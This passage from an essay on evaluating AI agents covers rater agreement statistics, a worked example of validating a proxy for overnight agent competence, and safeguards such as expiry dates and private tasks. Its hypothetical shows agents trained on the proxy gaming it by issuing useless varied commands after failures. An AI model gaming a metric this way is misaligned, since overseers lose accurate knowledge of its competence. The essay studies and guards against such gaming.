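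Uuk and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently when one answer dominates. It puts chance agreement at about 18 per cent here and gives 0.67. The two statistics differ so much on the same ratings because the raters gave nearly everything the same score, which also leaves little evidence of whether they could tell strong studies from weak ones. The raters may also have agreed partly because they had seen the same AI-written assessments.

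Uuk and colleagues estimated how stricter or more lenient raters would have changed the conclusions. For agency, strict raters would have called the evidence "speculative", while lenient raters would have called it "highly plausible". So the conclusion about agency depends heavily on how strictly raters read the same three studies.

### A worked decision

Suppose a software company wants to know which AI agents it can leave working overnight. Two engineers separately read 20 transcripts of overnight jobs and mark the agent in each as "competent" or "not competent". They agree on 16. Each engineer marked "competent" on half the transcripts, so they would be expected to agree on 50 per cent by chance, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

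The engineers seem to mean roughly the same thing, which justifies looking for a proxy. But with only 20 transcripts, their true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, which would put kappa between about 0.2 and 0.8. They should reread the four transcripts they disagreed on. If one engineer marked agents down for stopping to ask questions, the two disagree about whether autonomy is part of competence, and they need to settle that before they look for a proxy.

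The company then tries a proxy it developed on older transcripts. When a command fails, a program checks whether the agent's next command is different. If it is different more than half the time, the program marks the agent competent. The program's marks match the engineers' judgements on 13 of the 16 transcripts on which the engineers agreed with each other. Coin tosses would do that well only about 1 per cent of the time, so the proxy probably tracks something the engineers care about.

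But the 16 transcripts were the easy ones. On each of the other four, the proxy can match only one engineer. Over all 20, it matches an engineer 15 times on average, or 75 per cent, while the engineers match each other 80 per cent of the time. That is still impressive for such a simple rule, but it would be much less so if the company had tried 40 rules on these same transcripts and kept the best. Even if all 40 were useless and independent, the chance that at least one would match 13 or more of the 16 is about one in three.

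The company should also check whether a test of programming knowledge matches the verdicts equally well. If it doesn't, the company can reasonably use the proxy to choose which transcripts an engineer reads first. But it shouldn't rely on the proxy to send the night supervisor home, because the proxy was wrong about three of 16 agents, and a single mistake overnight could destroy a customer's data.

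Now suppose the company tells its suppliers about the rule, and they train their agents on it. The engineers agree on 16 fresh transcripts, and the proxy matches their judgement on only nine. Coin tosses would do at least that well 40 per cent of the time, so there is no longer good evidence that the proxy works.

It is less certain that the proxy has become worse. Even if its accuracy hadn't changed, chance would produce a fall at least this large about one time in eight. About 50 transcripts from each period would usually be enough to show whether it has become worse. Until then, the company should stop relying on the proxy, because training on the rule was likely to weaken it and the company needs a positive reason to trust it.

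The mismatches can help show what went wrong. Suppose the engineers call eight of the fresh agents competent, while the proxy passes 15. All seven mismatches are bad work that scored well. The engineers still pass half the agents, so overnight work has apparently not improved even though the scores have risen. They might find that the seven agents follow every failed command with a slightly different but equally useless one, which the program counts as a new approach. If the proxy had instead failed as many good agents as it passed bad ones, the more likely cause would be a change in the models or the jobs. If the engineers had also stopped agreeing with each other, the company would need to re-examine the judgement as well as the proxy.

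### Whether a poor number beats none

Those who favour measuring argue that people have to make decisions anyway, and that impressions also have errors, of unknown size. Other people can check where a number came from and dispute it. Impressions also change over time. Someone who would have been amazed by an agent two years ago may call it ordinary today, and may not notice the change unless they wrote their standard down.

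The other side replies that a number tends to spread without its caveats. Forecasters have extrapolated METR's trend a long way while ignoring most of METR's warnings about it. Some numbers have no data behind them. Someone asked about a very unlikely event may say "1 per cent" because people usually express chances as percentages, even if one in 100,000 would be closer to what they believe. A decision based on the 1 per cent figure would treat the risk as about a thousand times greater than the person believes it is. Bean and colleagues warn that benchmarks with low construct validity can lead to poorly supported scientific claims, misdirected research, and policies without good evidence.

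A poor number can help or do harm depending on whether people add it to their judgement or replace their judgement with it. Suppose a manager estimates how many hours of supervision an agent will need each week and is typically wrong by 2 hours. A new measure is typically wrong by 6 hours, and its errors have nothing to do with hers. The best combination gives her estimate 90 per cent of the weight and the measure 10 per cent, and its typical error is

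√(0.9² × 2² + 0.1² × 6²) ≈ 1.9 hours

The poor number has helped very slightly. If she relies on it alone, her typical error triples.

A poor number is better than no number for someone who knows roughly how poor it is and gives it little weight. Supporters of poor numbers assume people will do this, but critics have good reason to doubt it. Replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the difficulty. Uuk and colleagues used labels instead of probabilities, but they still had to explain that "weakly plausible" doesn't mean "unlikely". When a score triggers a rule automatically, as it would under a legal limit, nobody can discount it, so it has to meet a much higher standard.

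### Safeguards for a proxy in use

Using several measures makes it harder for one bad measure to mislead people, if the measures fail in different ways. If each of four measures has a correlation of 0.5 with the target property and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of about 0.76 with it. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, that falls to about 0.59. Four coding tests with the same kind of automatic scoring would probably have correlated errors, so a company would learn more from one coding test, one simulated business, a record of how often people had to step in, and a check on whether the finished work held up.

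Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks private and adding a recognisable marker to the published ones so that leaks are easier to trace. They use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests they had already seen some of the originals.

Tasks also need renewing, and Bean and colleagues suggest having a program generate new ones. When the tasks change, testers should run some of the same models on both sets. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score means a worse model or a harder test.

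A proxy should also have an expiry date, after which people stop using it unless it passes a new comparison with expert judgement. Uuk and colleagues' 2026 review drew on evidence from models available by mid-2025, which they already considered a generation out of date. The owners of a proxy could set a limit of six months and retire the proxy sooner if suppliers start training on it or most agents get nearly full marks. They should choose these conditions in advance, because people who have built contracts and targets around a number will find reasons to keep it.

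People also need to keep recording the original judgement. In the worked example, the company discovered the problem only because the engineers were still reading transcripts after the proxy was in use. The engineers should judge a random sample every few months, before they see the proxy's scores, so that the scores don't influence them. A few transcripts from earlier years, mixed in without labels, would show whether the engineers' own standards had changed.
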